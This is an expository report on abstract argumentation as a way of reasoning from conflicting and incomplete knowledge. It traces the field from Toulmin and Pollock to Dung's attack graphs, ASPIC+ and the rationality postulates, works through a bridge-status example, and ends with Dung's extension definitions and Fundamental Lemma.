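# Abstract argumentation as a model of reasoning from uncertain and conflicting knowledge

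## The problem of conflicting and incomplete information

Abstract argumentation is a formal method for deciding what to accept when the available information is uncertain, incomplete or contradictory. It treats each line of reasoning as an argument, meaning a set of premises and the conclusion drawn from them. The arguments are nodes in a graph, and an arrow from one to another, called an attack, means that the first is a counterargument to the second. A rule called a "semantics" then determines which arguments a reasoner may accept together. The method grew out of philosophy and artificial intelligence in the 1980s and 1990s, and Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist then working in Bangkok, gave it its present form in 1995. Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, counts formal argumentation among three central methods for modelling reasoning that falls short of certainty.

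A simple example shows why such a method is needed. A traveller reads in a road bulletin that a bridge is open, but a driver coming the other way says it is closed. The traveller then learns that the driver may have been at another crossing. Most people would have some idea of what to make of this, but the logic of mathematical proof is of little use to them because the information is conflicting and incomplete.

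### What a contradiction does to classical logic

In classical logic, a conclusion follows from a set of premises when no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. No situation makes both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open" true, so no situation makes both true and some other statement false. Every statement therefore follows from these two premises.

The same result follows from an ordinary two-step derivation. If the bridge is open, then "the bridge is open or the moon is made of cheese" is also true, since an "or" statement needs only one true half. But the database also contains the claim that the bridge is not open, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same two steps can prove any other sentence. One contradiction about a bridge therefore makes the whole database useless, including the parts that have nothing to do with bridges.

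*Dialectic reasoning with inconsistent information* (Elvang-Gøransson, Krause and Fox, 1993) cites work by Dov Gabbay and Anthony Hunter on how people localise an inconsistency and often leave it unresolved if it does not affect what they are about to do.

In *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (1993), Benferhat, Dubois and Prade give two reasons not to remove contradictions before reasoning starts. There are usually several ways to restore consistency, and they lead to different results. Each way also discards some information, which may later turn out to have been correct. They attribute contradictions to general rules that have exceptions and to disagreement between sources, and more careful record-keeping would prevent neither.

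An older approach, which the logicians Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970, keeps the inconsistent stock of information and looks at its largest consistent parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) contains a compact example. One source reports that *p* and *q* both hold, another that *q* holds but *p* does not, and a third reports *s*. There are two maximal consistent subsets, meaning consistent sets to which one cannot add another of the reports without a contradiction:

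{*p* and *q*, *s*} and {not-*p* and *q*, *s*}

Both subsets entail *q* and *s*, so a cautious reasoner accepts those two statements and takes no position on *p*. A bold reasoner, who accepts whatever follows from at least one subset, accepts both *p* and not-*p*. Benferhat and colleagues found the cautious policy too unproductive and the bold one too permissive, and proposed an intermediate policy of accepting a conclusion if the information contains an argument for it and none for its negation. This policy never yields both a statement and its negation, but three or more accepted conclusions can still be jointly inconsistent. They therefore wanted a question-answering system to supply the argument along with its "yes", so that the user could see which answers rest on incompatible views of the facts.

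### Why conclusions must stay open to withdrawal

Prakken observes in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* (2018) that anything can be deduced from inconsistent information, but nothing useful from incomplete information. In the textbook example, birds typically fly and Tweety is a bird, so presumably Tweety flies. The premises do not guarantee this conclusion, and learning that Tweety is a penguin would overturn it. But a reasoner who refused to draw such conclusions would rarely reach any outside mathematics.

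What classical logic lacks here is a way to take a conclusion back. Its consequence relation is monotonic. Write Σ for a set of premises, φ for a conclusion and ⊢ for "entails". Then:

if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ, for any additional premises Σ′.

Every situation that makes the larger set of premises true also makes the smaller set true and so, by the definition of "follows", makes φ true. More information can therefore add conclusions but never cancel one. Reasoning is nonmonotonic, or defeasible, when adding information can make a reasonable conclusion no longer reasonable.

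Writing the exceptions into the rule (birds that are not penguins, kiwis or ostriches, and have no broken wing, fly) does little to save deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* objects to the parallel proposal for laws of nature on the grounds that the list would be unmanageable and would have to include exceptions that nobody has met yet or can imagine. Even with a complete list, applying the rule to Tweety would require proving that none of the exceptions holds, which somebody who knows only that Tweety is a bird cannot do. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the same obstacle in 1969, when they tried to give computer programs a logic for planning actions. No program could check everything that might go wrong, so they needed a presumption that an action will succeed once a few essential conditions hold.

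People sometimes withdraw a conclusion without receiving new information. For example, someone who sees wet streets may infer that it has been raining, then withdraw that conclusion after remembering that the street cleaners come today. Researchers therefore distinguish retraction prompted by new information from retraction that comes from thinking longer about information one already has. Formal work has mostly concentrated on the first kind.

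Giving up monotonicity raises the question of what should replace it, since a logic in which any new fact might upset any old conclusion would be worthless. Many logicians settle for a weaker guarantee, cautious monotony. With |~ for defeasible consequence, it reads:

if Σ |~ ψ and Σ |~ φ, then Σ ∪ {φ} |~ ψ.

A reasoner who has already concluded φ may add it as a premise without losing any other conclusion. A stronger version, rational monotony, allows the same for any premise whose negation did not follow from the old information. It is more controversial, and Robert Stalnaker published a counterexample to it in 1994.

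### From Toulmin's layout to Dung's graph

The idea that reasons can be good without being conclusive goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished scientific proof from everyday reasoning about what holds "for the most part". Its modern history begins with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who complained in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that logicians had neglected how people ordinarily argue. Toulmin divided an argument into a claim, the data that support it, and a warrant, which is the general principle that justifies the step from data to claim. He also allowed for a rebuttal, an exceptional circumstance in which the warrant does not apply. In the traveller's case, the data are the entry in the bulletin, the claim is that the bridge is open, and the warrant is that such bulletins are right. A flood since the bulletin came out would be a rebuttal. Toulmin's idea of a rebuttal built on the work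 of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had pointed out that an offer and an acceptance ordinarily make a contract, but not if one of the parties was insane.

The American philosopher John Pollock turned such observations into a formal system. In *Justification and Defeat* he distinguishes conclusive reasons, which entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which only create a presumption. Prima facie reasons have two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support it. For example, an object's looking red is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts that reason without providing evidence that the object is some other colour. Pollock had the theory by 1979 but published it only in 1987, later explaining that "being ignorant of AI, I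 did not think anyone would be interested".

Researchers in AI also came to defeasible reasoning, separately. Around 1980 they developed several nonmonotonic logics, including Raymond Reiter's default logic, which permits a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else one knows. In the survey *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock criticized these systems as accounts of human thought, calling them "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve". By the late 1980s some AI researchers, Ronald Loui among the first, had started to describe nonmonotonic inference as a competition between arguments.

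Papers at a 1993 conference on uncertainty in AI combined arguments with degrees of certainty. One group, at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, had medical decisions in mind. Fox (1985) had already suggested that a computer could use words such as "possible", "plausible" and "probable" without attaching numbers to them. For instance, a proposition is possible if none of its necessary conditions fails, and probable if it is possible and at least one item of evidence favours it. When compelling evidence contradicted a conclusive argument, Fox wanted the system to report the conflict or investigate its sources instead of averaging the two. In *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (1993), Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson attached to each conclusion its grounds and a label for the confidence that those grounds warrant. They thought a system should be able to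 hold contradictory conclusions, since contradictory opinions are common in medicine and science depends on rival theories. The companion paper by Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues graded arguments by the counterarguments that one can build against them. Benferhat and colleagues, in Toulouse, independently added levels of certainty to the premises.

All three of these 1993 papers name Toulmin, and the London group described its work as based on his. Prakken's judgment that Toulmin's work had hardly any link to computational argumentation until about 2000 may still be right about the field as a whole. The London papers also caused confusion over terms, because Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues used Pollock's word "undercut" for an attack on a premise. This report calls such an attack "undermining" and uses "undercutting" in Pollock's sense.

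Every earlier system had its own account of an argument's internal structure. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, left that structure out and represented arguments as points in a graph, with arrows for the attacks between them. Dung's guiding principle is the proverb "The one who has the last word laughs best", illustrated by an exchange between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war and who disagree over which side is blocking negotiations. I blames A's government for not recognising I's government. A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either. At this point neither can win. I then adds that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition, and A has no answer, so I has the last word. The outcome depends only on which of the three arguments attack which, and not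 on what they say about diplomacy. Dung showed that default logic, Pollock's 1987 system and several approaches to logic programming all follow this pattern and differ only in how they build their arguments. This result, more than the definitions themselves, explains why the graph became the field's common representation.

### The bridge case

The traveller's information yields three arguments, each with a single doubtful premise.

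- A: The bridge is open, because the bulletin lists it as open and such bulletins are right. That such bulletins are right has certainty 0.6.
- B: The bridge is closed, because the driver says so and the driver's report concerns this bridge. That the report concerns this bridge has certainty 0.7.
- C: The driver's report does not concern this bridge, because the driver was at another crossing. That the driver was at another crossing has certainty 0.8.

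Everything else is certain: what the bulletin lists, what the driver said, and that if the driver was at another crossing, the report was about that crossing. A and B have contradictory conclusions, so B rebuts A. C undermines B by contradicting one of B's premises, but does not address whether the bridge is open.

At this stage, the three figures only rank certainty. Benferhat and colleagues use numbers between 0 and 1 in this way to sort information into layers by reliability. Only the order matters, so 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would serve as well as 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.6 does not mean that the bulletin is right six times out of ten. The figures for B and C could not be probabilities of the statements they go with, because the report would then concern this bridge with probability 0.7 and not concern it with probability at least 0.8, which adds up to more than 1. They are acceptable as ranks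 because they record how firmly different pieces of information support incompatible statements. A later step uses the figures as probabilities, and they will need a separate interpretation there.

### Two meanings of "acceptable"

Whether an argument is acceptable depends on which definition of acceptability is used. In *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation* (1998), Amgoud and Cayrol distinguish two notions that had developed in parallel.

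For Dung, an argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if the set attacks every attacker of the argument. Acceptability has no degrees. Suppose that arguments have degrees of certainty, and that an attack counts only if the attacker is at least as certain as its target. B (0.7) then defeats A (0.6), and C (0.8) defeats B. A cannot defeat B by itself, but it is acceptable with respect to {C} because C defeats its only attacker. This recovery of A is usually called reinstatement.

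Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues (1993) treat acceptability as a degree of certainty. They sort arguments into five nested classes according to which counterarguments exist, regardless of whether those counterarguments are themselves countered. B is a consistent argument against A's conclusion, so A drops to a lower class, and C cannot restore it to the higher one.

Amgoud and Cayrol use an abstract example with the same order of strength as the bridge case, each attacker stronger than its target, and conclude that A should be acceptable once one considers the attacks on its attackers. Prakken more bluntly finds the 1993 classes somewhat ad hoc because they have no place for defence. The criticism is fair if the question is which side wins an exchange. The London group, however, was asking how confident a doctor may be in a conclusion, and wanted a finer grading than true or false, which Dung's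 definition does not provide. In the bridge case, a traveller who compares only the direct arguments for and against will believe the driver, at 0.7 against 0.6, while one who follows the chain of defence will believe the bulletin.

### The steps in order

A reasoner who wants to get from the raw information to a verdict on the bridge has this much to do:

1. Build the arguments that the information supports, and find the counterarguments to each, including those that speak against a premise and not against the conclusion.
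2. Compute which arguments survive, given the attacks and the relative strength of attacker and target.
3. Choose a rule of acceptance where the rules disagree, as they can when two arguments attack each other and nothing breaks the tie.
4. Grade the proposition itself, "the bridge is open", by the strongest arguments for and against it.
5. Decide whether several arguments on the same side add up, and if so, whether to a score or to a probability.
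6. Allow for arguments and attacks that may be missing, such as the report of a second driver whom the traveller has not met.

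## Building arguments and finding the counterarguments

Dung's theory takes the arguments and the attacks between them as given. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin) divides reasoning from a knowledge base into three steps: constructing the arguments and attacks, deciding which arguments to accept, and identifying the conclusions of the accepted arguments. The abstract theory covers only the second step. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) points out that it therefore gives no guidance on how to model an actual problem. An attack missed in the first step can change which arguments are accepted, and the finished graph will not show that it is missing.

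### What counts as an argument

The simplest construction takes a knowledge base Σ, a set of formulas that may contradict one another, and applies classical logic to parts of it. Benferhat and colleagues call a subset S of Σ an argument for a conclusion φ under three conditions:

- S is consistent (S ⊬ ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction).
- S entails φ (S ⊢ φ).
- S is minimal: without any one of its formulas, it no longer entails φ.

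The consistency condition prevents two contradictory reports about a bridge from proving that the moon is made of cheese. Minimality matters once arguments attack each other. If A could include the unneeded premise that the ferry is running, news that the ferry has stopped would count against A, even though A's conclusion doesn't depend on the ferry.

An argument includes its premises as well as its conclusion, and Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues show why this is useful with a joke from the playwright Ludvig Holberg. Their database contains the facts that Karen is a mother, that mothers are not stones, and that neither mothers nor stones fly. It also contains a fallacious rule that implies Karen is a stone because she does not fly. So there is one argument that Karen is a stone and another that she is not. Each argument includes labels for the database entries it uses, so a user who distrusts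 the rule can discard every argument that depends on it and keep the others.

### Rebuttal, undermining and undercutting

Modgil and Prakken use one story to illustrate all the ways of attacking an argument. Suppose we believe that John was in Holland Park this morning. The park is in London, so John was in London. Jan then says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. His statement undermines our argument because it contradicts the premise that John was in the park.

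We might answer that we saw John there while jogging. We now infer "John was in Holland Park" from what we saw, so Jan's testimony rebuts our argument by contradicting its conclusion. Whether an attack undermines or rebuts an argument can therefore depend on how much of the reasoning we have written down.

Finally, we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park and that Jan is his friend and has a reason to lie. This undercuts Jan's testimony. It removes the support that a witness's word normally gives, but it is not evidence that John was outside Amsterdam.

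An argument can be undercut only at a step that can fail even when its premises are true. Modgil and Prakken therefore distinguish strict rules (→), whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from defeasible rules (⇒), whose premises only create a presumption in its favor. Each defeasible rule can have a name, and an argument undercuts another if it concludes that a named defeasible rule used in the other does not apply.

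An older usage calls an attack on a premise an "undercut" rather than "undermining". This can mislead, because in many systems the strength of the arguments matters for undermining but not for undercutting.

### From attack to defeat

An attack is a conflict between two arguments, and it becomes a defeat if it succeeds once their relative strength is considered. In Modgil and Prakken's definition, an argument X defeats Y if X undercuts Y, or if X rebuts or undermines some part of Y and X is not weaker than that part. Equally strong arguments with contradictory conclusions therefore defeat each other. Undercutting succeeds regardless of strength. One explanation is that an undercutter provides an exception to a rule, so there is no rival claim for it to outweigh.

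A knowledge base usually ranks individual premises and rules, but defeat requires a ranking of arguments. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) names the weakest-link and last-link principles as two of the most popular ways to derive the second ranking from the first. The weakest-link principle uses all the uncertain premises and rules in an argument, while the last-link principle uses only the last defeasible rule, or the premises if the argument has no defeasible rule.

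Modgil and Prakken give a case in which the two principles disagree. A professor is snoring in a university library, and three rules apply, here from weakest to strongest:

1. Someone who snores is misbehaving.
2. A professor may not be denied access.
3. Someone who misbehaves may be denied access.

It is also less certain that this person snores than that they are a professor. The argument for denying access uses rules 1 and 3, and the argument against uses rule 2. The last-link principle compares only rules 3 and 2, and rule 3 is stronger, so the professor has to leave. Under the weakest-link principle, the professor may stay, because the argument for denial contains both the weaker premise and the weakest rule.

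Some writers prefer the first result because the dispute is between two rules about access, and doubts about whether snoring is misbehaviour don't affect which rule takes priority. But Modgil and Prakken then give a second example, in which a person was born in Scotland and loves fitness. People born in Scotland are presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky, but fitness lovers presumably do not. The uncertainty about whether the person is Scottish should carry over to the conclusion that they like whisky, as the weakest-link principle requires. Since the two examples have the same form, choosing between the principles requires knowing whether the rules are norms or generalisations about facts.

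Comparing sets of rules also involves a less visible choice. Write Γ ⊴ Δ for "Γ is no stronger than Δ". For non-empty sets, Modgil and Prakken give two definitions:

- Elitist: Γ ⊴ Δ if some X in Γ satisfies X ≤ Y for every Y in Δ.
- Democratic: Γ ⊴ Δ if for every X in Γ there is some Y in Δ with X ≤ Y.

The verdict in the professor's favour depends on the elitist ordering. Under the democratic ordering, the strong rule 3 has no match on the professor's side, so the argument for denial still has the weaker premise but no longer has the weaker set of rules. Neither argument is weaker overall, so the two defeat each other. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a system for exploring arguments in natural language, combines the weakest-link principle with the democratic ordering.

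The outcome also depends on which parts of the arguments one compares. Suppose a librarian has a moderately strong argument that the professor did not misbehave. Under the last-link principle, this argument defeats the weak inference from snoring to misbehaviour, but it is weaker than the whole argument for denying access, because that argument ends in a strong rule. A system that compared whole arguments would therefore deny access for misbehaviour while also accepting that the professor did not misbehave. Modgil and Prakken avoid this by comparing the attacking argument with the part it attacks.

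In *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026) compare the four most widely used methods for handling a weaker argument's attack on a stronger one. If the stronger argument does not attack back, one method deletes the attack, another reverses it, a third keeps it, and the fourth keeps it and adds an attack in the opposite direction. If the arguments attack each other, all four methods keep only the stronger argument's attack.

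Deleting an attack can leave no attack between two conflicting arguments, so a reasoner might accept both. To prevent this, Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, revise the definition of a conflict-free set. They use the original attacks to determine which arguments can be accepted together, and defeats to determine which arguments can defend one another. All these methods assume the ranking is known. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) deals with rankings that are only partly known.

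### The bridge graph

The traveller already has the arguments A (the bulletin, 0.6), B (the driver, 0.7) and C (the other crossing, 0.8), each with one doubtful premise. Classical logic also yields an argument that is easy to overlook:

- B′: The driver was not at another crossing, because the report concerns this bridge, and a driver at another crossing would have reported on that one.

B′ has the same doubtful premise as B and uses it against C. C in turn undermines both B and B′. This gives five attacks:

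| Attack | Kind | Strength of attacker | Strength at the point of attack | Defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on B | rebuttal | 0.6 | 0.7 | no |
| B on A | rebuttal | 0.7 | 0.6 | yes |
| C on B | undermining | 0.8 | 0.7 | yes |
| C on B′ | undermining | 0.8 | 0.7 | yes |
| B′ on C | undermining | 0.7 | 0.8 | no |

Without the strengths, all five attacks count. The bulletin ties with the driver, and C ties with the driver's premise. Grounded semantics, the most cautious of Dung's rules, accepts none of the four arguments, because each is attacked and no unattacked argument defends it.

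Given the strengths, C defeats B and B′, and nothing defeats C. B still defeats A, while B′ defeats nothing and can be left out. This leaves a chain in which C attacks B and B attacks A. The weakest-link and last-link principles give the same result here because each argument has one doubtful premise and no defeasible rule.

### How many arguments a small base generates

B′ is one of several extra arguments. The bulletin also supports the conclusion that the driver's report does not concern this bridge, and the driver's report supports the conclusion that the bulletin is wrong. Adding these arguments changes neither result, but it shows how quickly a graph grows.

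A set of *n* logically independent facts yields at least 2ⁿ − 1 arguments, because each non-empty subset is a minimal consistent set of premises for the conjunction of its members. The minimum is 7 arguments for three facts, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty, even without any conflict among the facts. The number of conclusions is unlimited if one counts formulas separately, since an argument for *p* is easily turned into one for "*p* or *q*", "*p* or *q* or *r*", and so on.

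Much of this is repetition. *Some Options for Instantiation of Bipolar Argument Graphs with Deductive Arguments* (2023) starts with an argument for not-*b* from the premises *a* and "not-*a* or not-*b*", and another for *b* from *b* itself. The same formulas also yield an argument for not-*a*, which raises the question of whether adding it has any value. In the bridge case, B′ is worth adding because C would have no attacker without it, so arguments cannot be discarded just because they look redundant.

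*Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (2018) treats selecting arguments as a design decision, alongside choosing a logic and defining argument and attack. To build a descriptive graph, one starts with a given pattern of arguments and attacks and fills in their logical content. A generative graph instead contains the arguments that the knowledge base produces. A program can also work backwards from a question and construct only the arguments relevant to it.

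### Choosing a formalism

Deductive arguments like those built so far have the advantage of using only familiar classical logic. Every inference is valid, so any doubt is about the premises. Without priorities, however, these arguments add little to older methods. Under Dung's stable and preferred semantics, the acceptable sets of arguments correspond to the maximal consistent subsets that Rescher and Manor were already using in 1970. Resolving the conflicts requires something from outside the logic, such as a ranking.

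Another difficulty is that classical conditionals can be reversed, so "if P then Q" entails "if not Q then not P". For example, if "most men have no beard" is written as a classical conditional, it implies that someone with a beard is not a man. Adding the condition that "everything is normal" does not help, because the longer conditional can also be reversed. By contrast, a high probability of Q given P does not make not-P probable given not-Q.

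Modgil and Prakken use the example of Tweety the penguin to compare classical reasoning with defeasible rules. Suppose that Tweety was observed to be a penguin, that animals observed to be penguins normally are penguins, and that penguins are abnormal birds with respect to flying. A classical reasoner who assumes that Tweety is a normal bird can infer that Tweety is not a penguin, and hence that something was wrong with the observation. Ranking trust in the observation above the assumption of normality blocks this inference, but critics call such a ranking ad hoc because no general principle supports it. With defeasible rules, the argument against the observation cannot be constructed, and the conclusion is that Tweety does not fly, whatever the ranking.

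ASPIC+ specifies how to build arguments and find their counterarguments. It grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. The user chooses a language, strict and defeasible rules, premises that can be attacked and others that cannot, and a ranking of arguments. An argument is a tree of rule applications, so the definition does not itself require the premises to be minimal or consistent. Classical deductive arguments are a special case with no defeasible rules, in which the premises must be both minimal and consistent.

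ASPIC+ is attractive mainly because it can express how people ordinarily argue. In one common pattern, someone in a position to know says that something is true, so it presumably is. The philosopher Douglas Walton attached three critical questions to this pattern: was the speaker in a position to know, did the speaker say it, and is the speaker trustworthy? Modgil and Prakken read the first two as pointing to underminers and the last to undercutters.

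On that reading, a driver who was at another crossing was not in a position to know, so C undermines B. But ASPIC+ would also let the traveller treat the other crossing as an exception to the rule that drivers' reports are right. C would then undercut B, and would defeat it even if C's premise had a certainty of only 0.1. The drawback of a formalism that can represent so much is that it leaves this choice open.

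Assumption-based argumentation uses only strict rules and a set of assumptions, each with a contrary. One argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of the other's assumptions, so all attacks are undermining attacks. Attacks can also go in one direction only. This suits logic programs, in which a statement can be assumed false as long as it cannot be proved. A proof of the statement attacks that assumption without being attacked by it.

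The approach is simple, but careless modelling can still let a reasoner accept contradictory conclusions. Suppose a knowledge base contains two assumptions, that the bulletin is right and that the driver's report concerns this bridge. By one rule, the first assumption implies that the bridge is open, and by another, the second implies that it is closed. Neither argument derives the contrary of an assumption, so neither attacks the other, and a reasoner may accept both conclusions.

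### Consistency and closure

*On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007) proposed minimum standards, called rationality postulates, to rule out such results. An extension E is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together under a given semantics. Concs(E) is the set of conclusions of those arguments, and Cl(P) contains the statements in a set P and everything that strict rules derive from them.

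- Closure: Concs(E) = Cl(Concs(E)). Whatever follows strictly from the accepted conclusions is itself an accepted conclusion.
- Direct consistency: Concs(E) does not contain both a statement and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: Cl(Concs(E)) does not contain both a statement and its negation.

The same must hold for the conclusions that all extensions share. Closure and direct consistency together guarantee indirect consistency.

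Their main example concerns a man called John. John wears what looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He also often goes out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Two strict rules say that a married man has a wife and that a bachelor does not:

ring ⇒ married → wife

late nights ⇒ bachelor → no wife

The argument that John has a wife and the argument that he has none attack each other. But nothing attacks the shorter arguments that end in "married" and "bachelor", because neither statement is literally the negation of the other. Grounded semantics therefore accepts that John is married and that he is a bachelor, but neither that he has a wife nor that he has none. The result is directly consistent but violates the other two postulates. Applying the strict rules to it produces a contradiction.

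Published systems also had this fault. Caminada and Amgoud found the same result in Donald Nute's defeasible logic. A system by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor handled the John example correctly but failed when two conclusions together contradicted a third. Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari's system handled both cases correctly but failed when the conflict involved intermediate conclusions from several arguments. Extending the definition of conflict one case at a time still left larger combinations uncovered.

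They recommend supplying the missing rules by adding the transpositions of every strict rule. If φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ is a strict rule, replacing any φᵢ on the left with ¬ψ gives a rule for ¬φᵢ. In John's case, the new rules are that a man without a wife is not married and that a man with a wife is not a bachelor. The ring now supports an argument that John is not a bachelor, the late nights support one that he is not married, and grounded semantics accepts only the facts about the ring and the late nights.

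Preferred semantics, which selects the largest sets of arguments that can defend themselves, needs a further change. The argument for "bachelor" can still rebut the argument for "not a bachelor", and the argument for "married" can likewise rebut the one for "not married", so the two short arguments defend each other against their attackers. Caminada and Amgoud therefore restrict rebuttal to the conclusions of defeasible rules. "Not a bachelor" comes from a strict rule, so a counterargument must attack something earlier in the argument. With both transposition and restricted rebuttal, all three postulates hold under grounded, complete and preferred semantics. Restricting rebuttal without transposition would make things worse, because the arguments for "wife" and "no wife" would stop attacking each other and a reasoner would accept both.

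They also considered adding every rule that classical logic validates. These would include rules that derive any statement from *p* and not-*p*, so two conflicting arguments could be combined to attack an unrelated third. Transposition avoids this and adds few rules, since a rule with *k* premises has at most *k* transpositions.

Caminada and Amgoud did not consider the strength of arguments. Modgil and Prakken extended the result to ASPIC+ with priorities, provided that the unattackable premises are consistent, the strict rules can be reversed as just described, and the ranking is reasonable. Both the weakest-link and last-link rankings meet the last condition.

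Not everyone accepts restricted rebuttal. *ABDA-NL* also allows rebuttal of strictly derived conclusions, citing an experiment in which this came closer to people's judgements. It uses grounded semantics, for which Caminada and Amgoud did not need the restriction. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) instead lets an argument rebut several conclusions of its target jointly, and evaluates the arguments in a graph that records both support and attack.

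### Does abstraction hide modelling errors?

Many authors skip all this and draw a graph directly from a story. Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, object that such graphs are ad hoc and that the lessons people draw from them may not hold in general. They discuss a conversation in which Tom wants to go on a hike because there is time. Ben says that clouds are a sign of rain, so they should cancel. Tom replies that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says that the clouds are not mist but will not grow, so it will stay dry and the hike can go ahead.

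An earlier paper had drawn this as a chain in which Dan's argument attacks Tom's reply, Tom's reply attacks Ben's argument, and Ben's argument attacks the plan to hike. Counting the attacks puts Dan against hiking, although he favours it. The paper concluded that Dung's graphs cannot represent support between arguments. When Prakken and de Winter write the arguments out in ASPIC+, Dan's prediction of dry weather also conflicts directly with Ben's prediction of rain. The new graph includes that attack, and Dan's argument is compatible with the plan to hike, so the example is not a counterexample to Dung's approach.

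Defenders of the abstract approach concede much of this. Baroni and colleagues say that treating the graph as a complete theory of argumentation is an oversimplification. They see Dung's theory as a calculus of conflict that needs other components, and they say its simplicity lets researchers study conflict without the distracting details of particular logics. In *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, Brewka and Woltran (2010) add that researchers who translate a formalism's arguments into a Dung graph don't have to define a separate semantics for it. They too find the graphs inadequate for some purposes, such as representing the standards of proof that courts use. Prakken and de Winter regard abstraction as indispensable, but they object to graphs that have no worked-out arguments behind them.

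That narrower complaint is convincing, and the bridge case supports it. Someone who drew the graph straight from the traveller's story would probably include A, B and C but leave out B′. C would then have no attacker, so grounded semantics would accept C and reject B, giving the result that the bridge is open, even without any information about strength. With B′ in the graph, grounded semantics gives no result about the bridge. The three-argument graph looks sensible, and someone could discover the omission only by going back to the premises.

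## Computing which arguments are accepted

After the failed attacks are removed, the traveller's graph is a chain in which C attacks B and B attacks A. The next step is to work out which of the three arguments to accept. The definitions below apply to any graph, and "attack" means any arrow that remains after the first step. In the bridge case, these arrows are the defeats.

### Dung's definitions

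Dung defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR. Let S be any subset of AR.

- Conflict-free set: there are no X and Y in S such that X attacks Y. No member of S attacks another member or itself.
- Acceptability: X is acceptable with respect to S if, for every Y that attacks X, some Z in S attacks Y. In other words, S defends X against all its attackers.
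- Admissible set: S is conflict-free, and every X in S is acceptable with respect to S. Such a set can defend itself without outside help.
- Characteristic function: F(S) = {X ∈ AR : X is acceptable with respect to S}. F turns a set into the set of all arguments that it defends. A conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when S ⊆ F(S).
- Complete extension: S is conflict-free and S = F(S). It contains every argument it defends, and no others.
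- Grounded extension: the smallest S for which S = F(S). It contains only what every complete extension contains.
- Preferred extension: S is admissible, and no larger admissible set contains it. It is a self-defending position that cannot grow any further.
- Stable extension: S is conflict-free, and for every Y outside S, some X in S attacks Y. It takes a side on every argument.

In the bridge chain, the conflict-free sets are ∅, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}. Neither {A} nor {B} is admissible, because A does not attack its attacker B, and B does not attack its attacker C. The sets ∅ and {C} are admissible but not complete, because ∅ leaves out C, which has no attackers, and {C} leaves out A, which it defends. {A, C} is therefore the only complete extension, and it is also grounded, preferred and stable.

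Dvořák and Dunne point out in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* that Dung's four kinds of extension coincide in every finite graph without cycles. They can differ when arguments attack each other, directly or in a ring.

### The Fundamental Lemma

Dung's central result concerns what a reasoner may add to an admissible set. Suppose that S is admissible and that X and X′ are both acceptable with respect to S. Then:

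(1) S ∪ {X} is admissible, and

(2) X′ is acceptable with respect to S ∪ {X}.

The proof needs only the definitions.

1. S attacks every attacker of X′, and S ∪ {X} attacks everything that S attacks. This proves (2). For the same reason, S ∪ {X} defends all its own members.
2. To prove (1), it remains to show that S ∪ {X} is conflict-free. Since S is conflict-free, any conflict must involve X.
3. Suppose some Y in S attacks X. Because X is acceptable with respect to S, some Z in S attacks Y. Then two members of S are in conflict, which is impossible.
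4. Suppose instead that X attacks some Y in S. Because S is admissible, some Z in S attacks X, and step 3 has ruled that out.
5. Suppose finally that X attacks itself. X is acceptable with respect to S, so some Z in S attacks X, which step 3 has again ruled out.

Dung's printed proof skips the last case, but the same reasoning covers it.

The lemma means that a reasoner can add defended arguments one at a time, in any order, and never has to remove one. It also implies that every preferred extension is complete, because if a preferred extension defended an argument outside it, adding that argument would give a larger admissible set.

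Dung uses the lemma to prove that every framework has at least one preferred extension. The empty set is always admissible, since it has no members to defend. In a finite framework, one can start with the empty set and repeatedly add one or more arguments to form a larger admissible set. When no larger admissible set contains the current one, the current set is a preferred extension. Adding an argument that the set defends is one way to enlarge it, but sometimes a larger admissible set exists even when the current set defends no argument outside itself.

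With infinitely many arguments, this process may never end. Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, write out the proof for that case. The proof starts with a family of admissible sets in which, of any two, one contains the other. Any two arguments in the union of the family already occur together in one of the sets, so they cannot conflict, and each argument is defended by the set it came from. The union is therefore admissible. Zorn's Lemma, a standard principle of set theory, then guarantees an admissible set that no other admissible set contains.

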